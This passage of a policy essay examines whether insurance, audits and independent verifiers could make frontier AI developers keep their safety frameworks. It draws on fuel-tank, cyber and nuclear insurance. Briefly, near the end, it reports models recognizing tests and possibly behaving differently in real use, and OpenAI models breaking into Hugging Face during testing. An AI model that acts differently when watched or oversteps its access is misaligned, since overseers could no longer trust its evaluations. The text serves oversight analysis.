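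Overconfidence is one such distortion. Suppose the developer's executives believe the yearly chance of the $2 billion accident is 1 percent without the safeguard and 0.25 percent with it. They think the safeguard saves $15 million a year, so they won't spend $40 million on it. If they have to buy insurance from an insurer that knows the true figures, the safeguard lowers their premium by $60 million, so they buy it.

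Trout finds overconfidence and several other distortions in frontier AI. Founders of young companies tend to be optimistic, and the developer most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Developers expect a few winners to dominate the market, so they favor research that improves their products over research into rare disasters. Safety research has high upfront costs, and competitors can copy the results. An accident at one developer could also turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did with American nuclear companies. Each developer bears only part of that damage, so it has an incentive to let the others pay for safety.

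The evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risk is suggestive. Trout cites press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey shows that researchers are worried, but not how much developers ought to spend on safety. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, though AIUC did not fund the research.

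Insurance would correct some of these distortions better than others. Suppose the safeguard also delays a release and loses the developer $100 million in sales to a competitor. The safeguard then costs $140 million in total, but dropping it would raise a fair premium by only $60 million. Trout concedes that fair premiums alone would not change a developer's choice in such a race. The insurer would have to require the safeguard as a minimum standard, and a developer that could operate without insurance could refuse.

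Trout was surprised to find that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages owed, was not the main problem for the largest developers. The test was whether a company could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet and Microsoft clearly could, while some start-ups could not. But a company that can pay $20 billion may still be judgment-proof against what OpenAI calls severe harm. Trout acknowledged in 2026 that a large enough catastrophe would leave developers unable to pay.

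Insurers may not try very hard to prevent losses, even where incentives are badly distorted. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million than to smaller ones. Specialist insurers and mutuals have better records of preventing losses, and Trout's proposed insurance mandate for frontier developers would favor them.

### Fuel tanks, drivers and polluters

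The most detailed evidence that insurance prices can change behavior comes from gas stations. In the late 1980s, the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to cover those costs. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, however old or leaky it was, and fuel taxes paid for most of the rest.

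Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, and Indiana kept its own going without major changes. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003:

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Change |
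|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks declined everywhere, partly because federal rules forced owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did. Over eight years, the difference amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks and roughly $400 million less in cleanup costs.

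Private insurers gave owners a reason to replace bad tanks. Zurich, for example, charged about $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A new double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. About the same share of gas stations closed in Michigan and Illinois, so Michigan didn't reduce leaks just by driving more stations out of business.

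The study has some weaknesses. Only one state changed its system, and it started with the highest leak rate, so it had the most room to improve. Owners with private insurance might also have left leaks unreported to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues consider this unlikely because owners faced fines of $11,000 a day for not reporting a suspected leak, and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank.

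The state funds also show that adherence conditions can go unenforced. Tank owners had to meet federal technical standards to be paid, but a federal official told the researchers that administrators didn't always use their power to withhold payment, because cleaning up the leak was "a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice". In the model's terms, that priority made q low. A court or regulator could likewise put compensating an AI developer's victims ahead of enforcing the condition.

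Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) add in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can work where fines fail, because a small firm can escape a fine by going bankrupt. A gas station is like the developer with $500 million in assets, because a large leak can cost more than the business is worth.

Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) examined an American car insurer's program in which drivers could accept temporary monitoring for a possible discount. Trout reports that drivers who volunteered became 30 percent safer. But safer drivers were also more likely to volunteer, so a simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers would exaggerate the benefits of monitoring. An AI insurer would face the same problem if the most careful developers were the first to accept an adherence condition.

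In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Cohen and Dehejia found that insuring more drivers led to more traffic deaths. They used data from every American state between 1970 and 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory. Changes in the law let them separate the effect of insurance from the tendency of certain kinds of drivers to buy it. They also estimated that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability to each other, raised deaths by about 6 percent. The wider research on no-fault laws is less clear, and Trout cites a review that found no conclusive evidence of more accidents.

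Chen and colleagues also found an unfavorable result for Chinese companies in *New Evidence of Moral Hazard* (2022). Trout interprets their study as showing that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increases harm overall. Shi and colleagues (2023) found at best a weak improvement in another study of China's pollution insurance, so the Chinese evidence is mixed.

These four studies conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Michigan's tank owners had cover both before and after 1995, and Jin and Vasserman's drivers all had insurance. Both studies show that well-designed insurance makes people safer than badly designed insurance does. Cohen and Dehejia, and Chen and colleagues, examined whether people are safer with insurance than without it, and their results were discouraging.

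Trout argues that insurance reduces harm from catastrophic pollution, and cites the tank study among the evidence. I don't think the study can support that claim, because a typical leak cost about $125,000 to clean up and Trout counts an accident as catastrophic only above $100 million. The study is better evidence that an insurer already covering a developer should vary the price with the developer's safeguards. Doing so would be harder for AI, since an insurer can look up a tank's age and material but not the quality of a developer's testing.

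### Are insurers good regulators?

Law professors have argued over how often insurers make their customers safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue made the case for insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). In Trout's summary, they compare insurers to regulators that set standards and monitor behavior, and to courts that investigate harm and decide who caused it. The insurers' tools they list include requiring certain safety practices and refusing claims when the customer breaks the terms, which are the two parts of an adherence condition.

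Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers have reasons to reduce risks, even though those risks create demand for insurance. Once an insurer has set the premium, it keeps the money it would have paid out for any accident it prevents. Lower risks also let it offer cheaper cover and win customers. And a company that willingly accepts safety requirements shows that it is probably a good customer. Parra and Winter go further and suggest that companies often buy insurance mainly for the insurer's help with managing risks.

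American car insurers are the usual example of insurers reducing risk. They jointly funded a research institute and tested how well cars protected people in crashes long before the federal safety agency did. They also lobbied for compulsory airbags. A few large insurers could organize this more easily than millions of drivers, and the insurers saved money whichever brand of car became safer.

Abraham and Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that such successes are less common than enthusiasts suggest. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a competitor, which can offer a lower premium because the risk has fallen. Insurers competing for business may also charge too little, or encourage customers to meet requirements superficially and hide information. An AI insurer that spent millions learning to test one developer's models would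 have the same problem if the developer could take the results to another insurer the following year.

They also object to counting retentions as a way for insurers to regulate, since a retention is just the uninsured part of the loss. The model supports this objection, because the developer responds to a retention exactly as it would to having no insurance for that amount. Trout considers the objection misleading, because even a small retention can affect behavior disproportionately.

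The two sides disagree less about AI than their papers' titles suggest. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm and that specialists can be good at it. Their argument about competition is also weaker for an insurer with few competitors, because it keeps more of the benefit from its safety work. The nuclear insurers that inspect power plants are in roughly this position. A condition requiring a frontier developer to follow its safety policy would probably work best with a single specialist insurer, but today's market looks very different.

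### Fewer accidents or fewer lawsuits?

A liability insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by making claims harder to win, and only the first makes anyone safer.

Suppose a developer has a 4 percent yearly chance of causing $2 billion of harm, and the victims have to prove that the developer was careless. They succeed half the time, so the insurer's expected payout is $40 million. The insurer has $8 million to spend on either lawyers or engineers. Lawyers could keep damaging test results out of court, which would halve the victims' chance of success and save the insurer $20 million. Engineers could cut the chance of an accident to 3 percent, which would save the insurer only $10 million. The insurer hires the lawyers, although only the engineers would have reduced the harm.

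Trout describes lawyers, supplied by cyber insurers after a breach, who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company because those findings could have become evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely to lose a lawsuit, but also less likely to fix the problem. Talesh (2015) found that insurers covering discrimination and harassment claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued.

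Danzon (1985) observed in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice* that American doctors bought almost complete cover against malpractice claims, even though in theory a careful defendant owes nothing under negligence law and so doesn't need liability insurance. Danzon's explanation is that courts make mistakes about who was negligent, so even careful doctors want someone to pay for their defense. Making doctors bear part of each payout would encourage them to be careful, but it would also give the insurer less reason to fight claims. An AI insurer would face the same trade-off in deciding how much of each payout a developer must bear (its retention).

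Negligence law could also make an insurer reluctant to write a precise adherence condition. If the contract requires a hacking test before every release, victims can use a missing test result as evidence. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers all the leading developers might not want to fund research that raises the industry's standards. An insurer that gives serious safety advice can also be sued if the advice is bad.

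Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In the example, if victims no longer had to prove carelessness and always won, the insurer would save $20 million from the engineers' work and nothing from the lawyers'. Strict liability would also give the developer itself more reason to be careful. The $40 million safeguard was worth keeping only because the developer expected to pay for every accident. If victims won half their cases whether or not the safeguard was in place, it would save an uninsured developer $30 million a year, less than its cost, and the developer would drop it.

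Trout points to workers' compensation as a success for this approach. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also changed greatly in those years, so the insurers can't be credited with the whole decline.

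Disclosure rules can help even without strict liability. Laws that force companies to report data breaches have made it harder for cyber insurers to save money by hiding breaches, and Trout hopes that California's SB 53 will do the same for AI. Neither reform would end legal disputes. For example, a developer facing strict liability could still argue that the criminals would have carried out the attack without its model.

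## Could an insurer tell whether a developer keeps to its safety policy?

The threat of losing cover influences a developer only if its insurer is likely to discover a lapse. In the earlier example, even an 80 percent chance of discovery was too low to make the developer keep the $40 million safeguard, because the insurer might still have chosen not to enforce the condition, or lost in court. A warehouse insurer can send someone to look at the sprinklers, but a frontier developer's insurer would need several kinds of records, most of them inside the company.

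| Evidence | What is public | What a law or an auditor could supply | What only the developer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework versions | The current text and, under California law, a justification for material changes | Confirmation that staff work from the published text | Drafts and planned changes |
| Test results | Summaries that the developer writes | Full results | Raw transcripts and abandoned test runs |
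| Release decisions | The release and the report that comes with it | Whether the right people approved it | Internal advice, minutes and messages |
| Exceptions granted | Those the developer discloses | A list of material departures from the framework | Minor or unrecorded exceptions |
| Incident reports | Those the developer or a victim discloses | Confidential reports to regulators | Near misses and full investigations |

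If the developer announces in March that it is dropping its hacking test, the insurer can read the announcement. If the developer quietly stops running the test but leaves the framework on its website, it has in effect granted itself an exception. Exceptions are the hardest item in the table for outsiders to trace, because a manager could approve one in conversation and leave no record.

Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An adherence condition could partly address this by requiring the developer to log each exception when granting it, with a name and a reason, and treating an unlogged exception as a breach in itself.

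California's SB 53 fills some of the gaps for the state but few for an insurer. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* praises the law's annual framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop", but the loop connects developers with regulators, not insurers. The state also has no routine way to check what it receives. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

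### The record of cyber insurers

Cyber insurers have tried for more than two decades to judge other companies' computer security precautions. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that these insurers did little to make their customers safer, and that AI insurers will often find the job harder.

Cyber insurers began with very little data. For years, breaches of personal data were almost the only incidents that companies had to report, so most early policies covered only those. Companies kept ransomware and espionage quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers eventually built up their own claims records, but attackers then changed their methods. An unexpected surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

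Cyber insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires, which often failed to show how a company had set up its defenses. The dispute between Travelers and ICS over multi-factor authentication was about this kind of gap. Because insurers could not measure precautions well, they mostly set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent money on better security saved little on its insurance.

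Insurers were also unsure which precautions to demand, and many required encryption and firewalls without good evidence about which controls worked best. They worried that a single failure at a company like Microsoft or Amazon could hit customers in every industry at once, so they limited how much cover they sold and kept retentions high.

Lawyers made the shortage of evidence worse. After an attack, the lawyers that insurers supply sometimes stop investigators from recording or sharing their findings, in case the findings help someone suing the insured company. As a result, Schwarcz and Wolff explain, insurers can't always tell from their own claims files which safeguards a customer had in place, even though they need that information to price future policies.

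An AI developer's insurer would face the same temptation after the attack on the hospitals. An insurance policy could reduce the damage by requiring the developer to routinely log which tests ran and which safeguards were on. American lawyers can often keep an investigation they commission out of court, but they have much less power to keep out records that a company makes in the ordinary course of business. The log would also help the victims sue, so the developer and the insurer would both have a reason to limit its detail.

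Replying to Schwarcz and Wolff in January 2026, Trout argued that the lack of data is a weak objection because every new risk starts without a record of losses. Trout also argued that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which was never possible with a nuclear power plant. Cyber insurers have also improved, and no longer rely only on annual questionnaires. They now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed on some controls that every customer must have, such as multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an intruder).

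Schwarcz and Wolff wrote three months earlier that many insurers still used questionnaires because they feared annoying customers, so the new methods may be less common than Trout implies. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable overall, but insurers could have made it profitable by raising premiums and broadening exclusions, without preventing any attacks.

### From companies that use AI to companies that build it

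Trout's reply is convincing for businesses that use AI. Suppose a retailer's chatbot quotes the wrong price in one conversation out of 200. An insurer that runs 600 simulated conversations has about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake. A simple program can check every answer against the price list. Thousands of companies use similar chatbots, so an insurer would soon have claims to learn from.

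The same test is easy to run for a frontier developer's most dangerous failures, but the results are hard to interpret. If a model gives real help with a weapon once in 100,000 attempts, the insurer needs about 300,000 attempts for the same 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once. Computers can make the attempts at modest cost, but someone with rare expertise has to judge which answers would help an attacker.

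Outside testing also reaches only the models a developer has released. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased one, and the break-in happened during an internal test. An insurer could have scanned OpenAI's public products every day without noticing anything wrong.

Insurers will have little claims data on catastrophes, however long they wait. If five developers each had a 1 percent yearly chance of causing one, an insurer covering all five would see a catastrophe about once in 20 years, and by then the models would have changed completely. Near misses should be more common, so incident reports are more useful to a developer's insurer than a record of past claims.

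Insurers can apply some cyber insurance controls directly to AI developers. Developers usually promise in their safety frameworks to protect model weights from theft, and an insurer can require multi-factor authentication on every account that can reach the weights, just as it would for a bank's customer records. Insurers have no comparable list of controls to require for other safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff find little consensus on how to make AI systems safer beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing, so an insurer might require the wrong things.

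Inspections can't do much about correlated losses, since even a well-run developer's mistake could harm thousands of businesses at once. Insurers also keep policy limits low because they fear such losses, and with little money at stake, they have little reason to pay for inspections.

Trout suggests that insurers who can't judge individual safeguards can still base premiums on things like the scale of deployment, so that a developer pays more as it takes more risk. This might restrain the industry as a whole, but it wouldn't help with an adherence condition, because a developer that had dropped its hacking test would pay the same as one that had kept it.

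### Certificates and auditors

The AIUC-1 standard is the closest thing to a ready-made checking tool. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Accredited audit firms such as Schellman review a company's policies and records, and testers try to make its AI agent leak data, give harmful advice or take actions it shouldn't.

This approach would suit an insurance policy that names specific tests, as the clause on hacking tests proposed earlier does. It can't show whether a developer follows its own framework, because AIUC-1 measures companies against AIUC's requirements. AIUC also has mixed incentives. It wants to avoid insuring dangerous companies, but it wants companies to seek its certificate, and a very demanding standard would deter some.

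OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An insurer renewing a developer's coverage in January could ask who the auditor is and what the contract covers, but might wait a long time for a report.

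The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require some AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Under the July text, the requirement would apply to a developer that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. The developer could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result.

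Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The IVO would assess whether the framework is adequate, covering risks from models that the developer uses only internally, and would report at least every six months. The developer would also have to send the Commerce Department the IVO's conclusion on whether it had followed the framework.

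An insurer would want to know both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. A developer that weakened its framework and then followed the weaker version could pass the yearly audit, but an IVO could judge the new version inadequate.

Representative Lori Trahan, who led the July bill with Obernolte, has since put forward a revised version without his formal support. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the revised bill still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Congress has passed neither version.

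The July bill gives insurers no special access. Auditors and IVOs would see unredacted records, but the developer could black out parts of the published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are what an insurer wants to read about. The insurer would therefore need a clause in its insurance policy entitling it to the full reports. The government's yearly account of incidents would be anonymous and aggregated, so it could help an insurer price coverage for the industry as a whole but not for an individual developer.

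An insurer that relied on a careless IVO would also have little recourse. The July text shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The main check on an IVO is the risk of losing its license. The government would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a suitable fix.

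It is also unclear who would do this work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), commenting on a different policy blueprint, points out that private assessors would have to start from scratch. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. The SAFE AI Act, a rival draft bill, would place government evaluators inside the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) likewise concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, since developers hold much of the relevant expertise.

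How quickly an insurer can detect a breach also matters. Suppose each routine check finished on February 28, the day before the developer secretly dropped its hacking test. The developer released the untested model on April 1, and criminals attacked the hospitals in June.

| Check | Latest date for the insurer to find out |
|---|---|
| Policy clause requiring the test result within 14 days of release | April 15 |
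| Quarterly outside tests, as under AIUC-1 | May 28 |
| IVO report every six months, published within 30 days | September 27 |
| Yearly compliance audit, published within 30 days | March 30 of the next year |

An IVO might act sooner, because the July bill requires a supplemental report within seven days if the IVO determines that an earlier finding no longer holds. But a contract that requires the developer to send the insurer each test result gives the earliest warning, because the insurer only has to notice that one is missing. A clause requiring the result before release would be even better.

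### What a completed test proves

A good test result may be harder to interpret than a missing one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported signs that their models sometimes recognize when they are being tested. In the hacking test, a model that recognized the hospital network as a replica might not attack it, but might then attack a real network when a criminal asked it to. Volkswagen's diesel cars once passed emissions tests in a similar way, although in that case engineers had written software to detect the test.

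A developer could keep its promise in full, and the insurer could still receive a clean, on-time result from an outside team about a dangerous model. An adherence condition doesn't protect the insurer if the promised test doesn't work, so the insurer should also ask the testers how realistic the test was and how often the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested.

Developers also change their models quickly. A team could test one version in March and release another in April after more training, and the report might appear to cover both. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights, would reveal the difference, because changing even one weight produces a different code. The testers could record the fingerprint of the model they tested, and an auditor could compare it with that of the model in use. The July bill requires a developer releasing a model to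 publish details such as the release date and the languages the model supports, but no such identifier.

Fingerprints of a model's weights wouldn't detect every relevant change. A developer can loosen the filters around the model or give it new tools without changing the weights. The insurance policy would have to state which of those changes require a new test, and a developer that updates its products every week would resist a long list.

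Promises that rest on the developer's own judgment, such as OpenAI's commitment to "sufficiently minimize" risks, are harder to check than any test. An auditor can confirm that the Safety Advisory Group met, that it saw the full results, and that the leadership considered its advice. These checks would expose a company that had skipped its own procedures, but they would not show whether a reasonable person would have reached the same decision.

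IVOs would take on that harder question, but the standard in the July bill is poorly suited to insurance. Under that standard, a model's protections are acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and $10 billion in expected harm would pass, even though the insurer would share in none of the benefits and might have to pay for part of the harm.

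An insurance policy could avoid arguments about vague promises by relying on the auditor's conclusion. For example, the developer might lose cover if the auditor reported a material deviation from the developer's framework. This would give the insurer a clear trigger, but a lot of money would depend on the auditor's wording, $27 million in the hospital case. The developer hires the auditor and can hire a different one next year, so the insurer would want the right to approve the choice.

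### The cost of asking questions

An insurer might decide not to check everything even if it could. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and customers to press AI insurers to keep their assessments light, as they have in cyber insurance. The D&O insurer that offered to help its customers prevent losses met the same resistance.

A thorough inspection could also cost more than the premium. Suppose an insurer collects a $2 million premium for $50 million of cover, and needs five specialists at $500,000 a year each to follow one developer closely. The team would cost $2.5 million before any claims. If six insurers with similar policies shared the team, each would pay about $420,000, but any of them could save that money by leaving the work to the other five.

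There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an insurer that offended one could lose a large part of its business. Developers would also worry about showing their test results to an insurer that covers their rivals. But few insurers are willing to cover them, so a developer that wants a high coverage limit can't easily find an insurer that asks fewer questions. A rich developer, though, can bear its own losses, and mostly does already.

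A compulsory audit would remove much of the commercial obstacle. Every developer would have to open its records to an auditor whichever insurer it chose, and giving the insurer a copy of the report would take almost no extra work. Insurers could then compete on price rather than on how few questions they ask.

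## What did compulsory nuclear insurance achieve?

American law requires every nuclear operator to prove it can pay for an accident, and the insurance contract lets the insurer's engineers inspect the plant at any time. An AI insurer would lack both today. The nuclear system paid victims promptly after the one serious accident it has faced, but it is much less certain whether it also made reactors safer.

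### Why Congress stepped in

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but insurers had no accident record to base prices on. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, then the industry's regulator, estimated that a very severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. No insurer would take on such a risk alone. Even after insurers pooled their money, their first policies had a limit of $60 million, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *About Us*. Utilities largely refused to enter the market without affordable cover, according to Trout.

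Congress responded in September 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Operators of large reactors had to carry private insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The law limited total liability for one accident to the sum of the two, $560 million, or 8 percent of the property damage in the study's worst case. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now regulates the industry, describes two aims. The law was meant to guarantee money for the public and to remove a barrier to private investment, not to make reactors safer.

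From 1975 Congress gradually replaced the government's share with a charge on reactor owners. In 2024 it extended the act to the end of 2065.

Insurers also concentrated the risk in one place. American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family living near a reactor has to claim for contamination against the operator's nuclear policy rather than its own home insurance. This exclusion lets each insurer in the pool know the most it could lose. Without it, an insurer might have to pay both its share of the pool's payment and claims on thousands of home and factory policies in the same county. The pool's main policy "dovetails closely" with the exclusion, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*. Insurers have been filing exclusions for AI too, but no compulsory policy covers the losses they exclude.

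### Who pays after an accident

NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Code of Federal Regulations give the current amounts for large reactors:

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the insurers' pool | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
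| Surcharge | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

The act sets the primary layer at the largest amount that private insurers will sell at a reasonable cost and on reasonable terms, so ANI in effect decides how much cover the law requires. The NRC required $450 million in 2023 and raised the figure after ANI offered more. But the $60 million that private insurers provided in 1957 would be worth roughly $700 million today, so they now provide less in real terms.

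A retrospective premium is a bill that owners receive only after an accident. If an accident causes $5 billion of harm, ANI pays the first $500 million and the owners divide the other $4.5 billion, which comes to $47.4 million per reactor. They pay in two installments, because no owner has to pay more than about $24.7 million per reactor in one year for the same accident. The company whose reactor failed pays no more per reactor than the others (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The NRC adjusts the maximum premium for inflation every five years, and in 2023 it rose by almost 25 percent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary-Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023).

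Billing owners after an accident works only if they can pay. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined this problem in 2004 for reactors owned by limited liability companies, which may have few assets beyond the plant. Every owner must show the NRC each year that it could pay, for example with a letter of credit or accounts showing that it could raise enough cash within three months. If an owner still fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, place a lien on its property and eventually suspend its license.

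The industry owes nothing beyond $16.3 billion. Congress has committed to deciding whether further relief is needed, but hasn't promised any particular amount.

### Who is liable, and for what

The operator's policy also covers other companies that are legally responsible for an accident. The model policy in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) insures the operator and "any other person or organization" liable for the damage, except the federal government. If a faulty valve causes an accident and residents sue the manufacturer, ANI pays from the operator's policy. Lawyers call this channeling, because every claim is paid from the same funds. Many other countries go further and let victims sue only the operator.

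Channeling saves suppliers from each buying their own nuclear cover and insurers from suing one another over fault, but it also gives suppliers less reason to be careful. Despite channeling, Japanese lenders hesitated over a $40 billion project to build reactors in Tennessee and Alabama because they feared liability for a meltdown, according to a Financial Times report republished in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had told them they would bear none but had not put this in writing.

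After a major accident, the operator and its insurers also give up several legal defenses. They can't argue that the operator took proper care or that the victim was careless, and they lose some protection from late claims. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their injuries. The operator can still object that victims failed to limit their own losses (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*).

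The waivers apply only if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which requires both a substantial release of radiation and serious harm outside the plant. Harm can count as serious if five or more people offsite die or are hospitalized within 30 days with radiation injuries, or if offsite damage reaches $5 million. The NRC decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not qualify, so nobody knows how well the waivers would work in practice.

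In 1988 Congress also restricted punitive damages for nuclear accidents, so the American scheme largely rules out the remedy that Weil wants courts to use against AI developers.

### What the insurers do

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the only pool that writes nuclear liability insurance in the United States. Its engineers inspect plants to set premiums, recommend improvements and help investigate claims. These inspections supplement those of the NRC and the industry's own safety body, according to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*. The engineers also give each site an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to its basic premium.

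The model policy also gives ANI's engineers a stronger power, because their findings can lead the insurers to suspend cover. If an engineer finds something "unduly dangerous", the insurers can ask the operator to correct it without delay. If the operator refuses, they can notify the operator and the regulator, and cover stops at midnight on the regulator's next business day. It resumes when the insurers confirm in writing that the danger is gone. The suspension affects only the operator and anyone else the insurers consider responsible, so a supplier they don't hold responsible stays insured.

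This right is close to an adherence condition, but it depends on the danger rather than on what the operator promised. An AI insurer with the same right could suspend a developer's cover over a missing hacking test even if the developer's safety framework had never included the test. The insurer and developer would probably disagree about what counts as unduly dangerous more often than their nuclear counterparts, since AI has nothing like the nuclear industry's engineering standards.

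A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers damage to the plants themselves. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this coverage at each reactor site to pay for stabilizing and cleaning up the plant. NEIL is the only company that sells it. NEIL is a mutual, owned by the utilities it insures. It employs its own nuclear engineers, and after heavy losses it can charge each member up to ten times that member's annual premium, according to AM Best, a firm that rates insurers. NEIL had never used that power when AM Best described it.

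NEIL also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities founded in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. It usually keeps the grades private, which makes it easier for operators to be frank but leaves the public with little information to judge the plants by.

A poor rating can raise an operator's premium, but probably not by much. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. Even if a surcharge doubled it, the increase would be about what a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns in a day at $45 per megawatt-hour. The threat of a surcharge therefore gives an operator little reason to make an expensive repair.

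Losing cover would be far more serious, because the NRC can suspend or revoke the license of a plant that lacks adequate financial protection. There is no well-known case of ANI suspending or canceling an operator's cover over a bad inspection. Operators may have quietly fixed problems to avoid losing cover, or ANI may have been reluctant to use a power that could close a plant.

### The payments and the forecasts

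In March 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused part of the fuel in a reactor at Three Mile Island to melt. Adjusters were ready to pay by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, who returned several thousand dollars they hadn't spent. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available in the primary layer at the time of the accident. No owner has ever had to pay a retrospective premium.

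The operator's own loss was much larger. Insurers paid it $300 million for damage to the plant, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, and the cleanup alone eventually cost about $1 billion.

At first sight, insurers also seem to have forecast serious accidents more accurately than the government did. The 1981 study of nuclear premiums that Trout cites put the insurers' expectation at about one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (equivalent to ten reactors running for 40 years). The government's Rasmussen Report of 1975 estimated one in every 20,000. A 1992 NRC study of what had happened at American plants found a rate closer to the insurers' figure.

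Today's premiums show how such a calculation works and why it exaggerates the insurers' skill. A premium of $1.1 million for $500 million of cover breaks even if a site uses up its whole limit once every 455 years, ignoring smaller claims, expenses and refunds. But insurers also charge for their expenses, and usually charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, so the method makes them look more pessimistic than they are. An insurer that overcharged out of caution would seem to have foreseen the danger. The 1981 study also appeared two years after Three Mile Island, while the government made its estimate four years before the accident. If the study used premiums set after the accident, the insurers had more evidence than the government did.

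A rate of one accident per 400 reactor-years would be much too high for the reactors running now. At that rate, 95 reactors would have a serious accident about every four years, and the United States has had none since 1979. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of damage to a reactor core somewhere in the country at about 0.5 percent a year, or about one accident in 19,000 reactor-years.

### Did the insurers make reactors safer?

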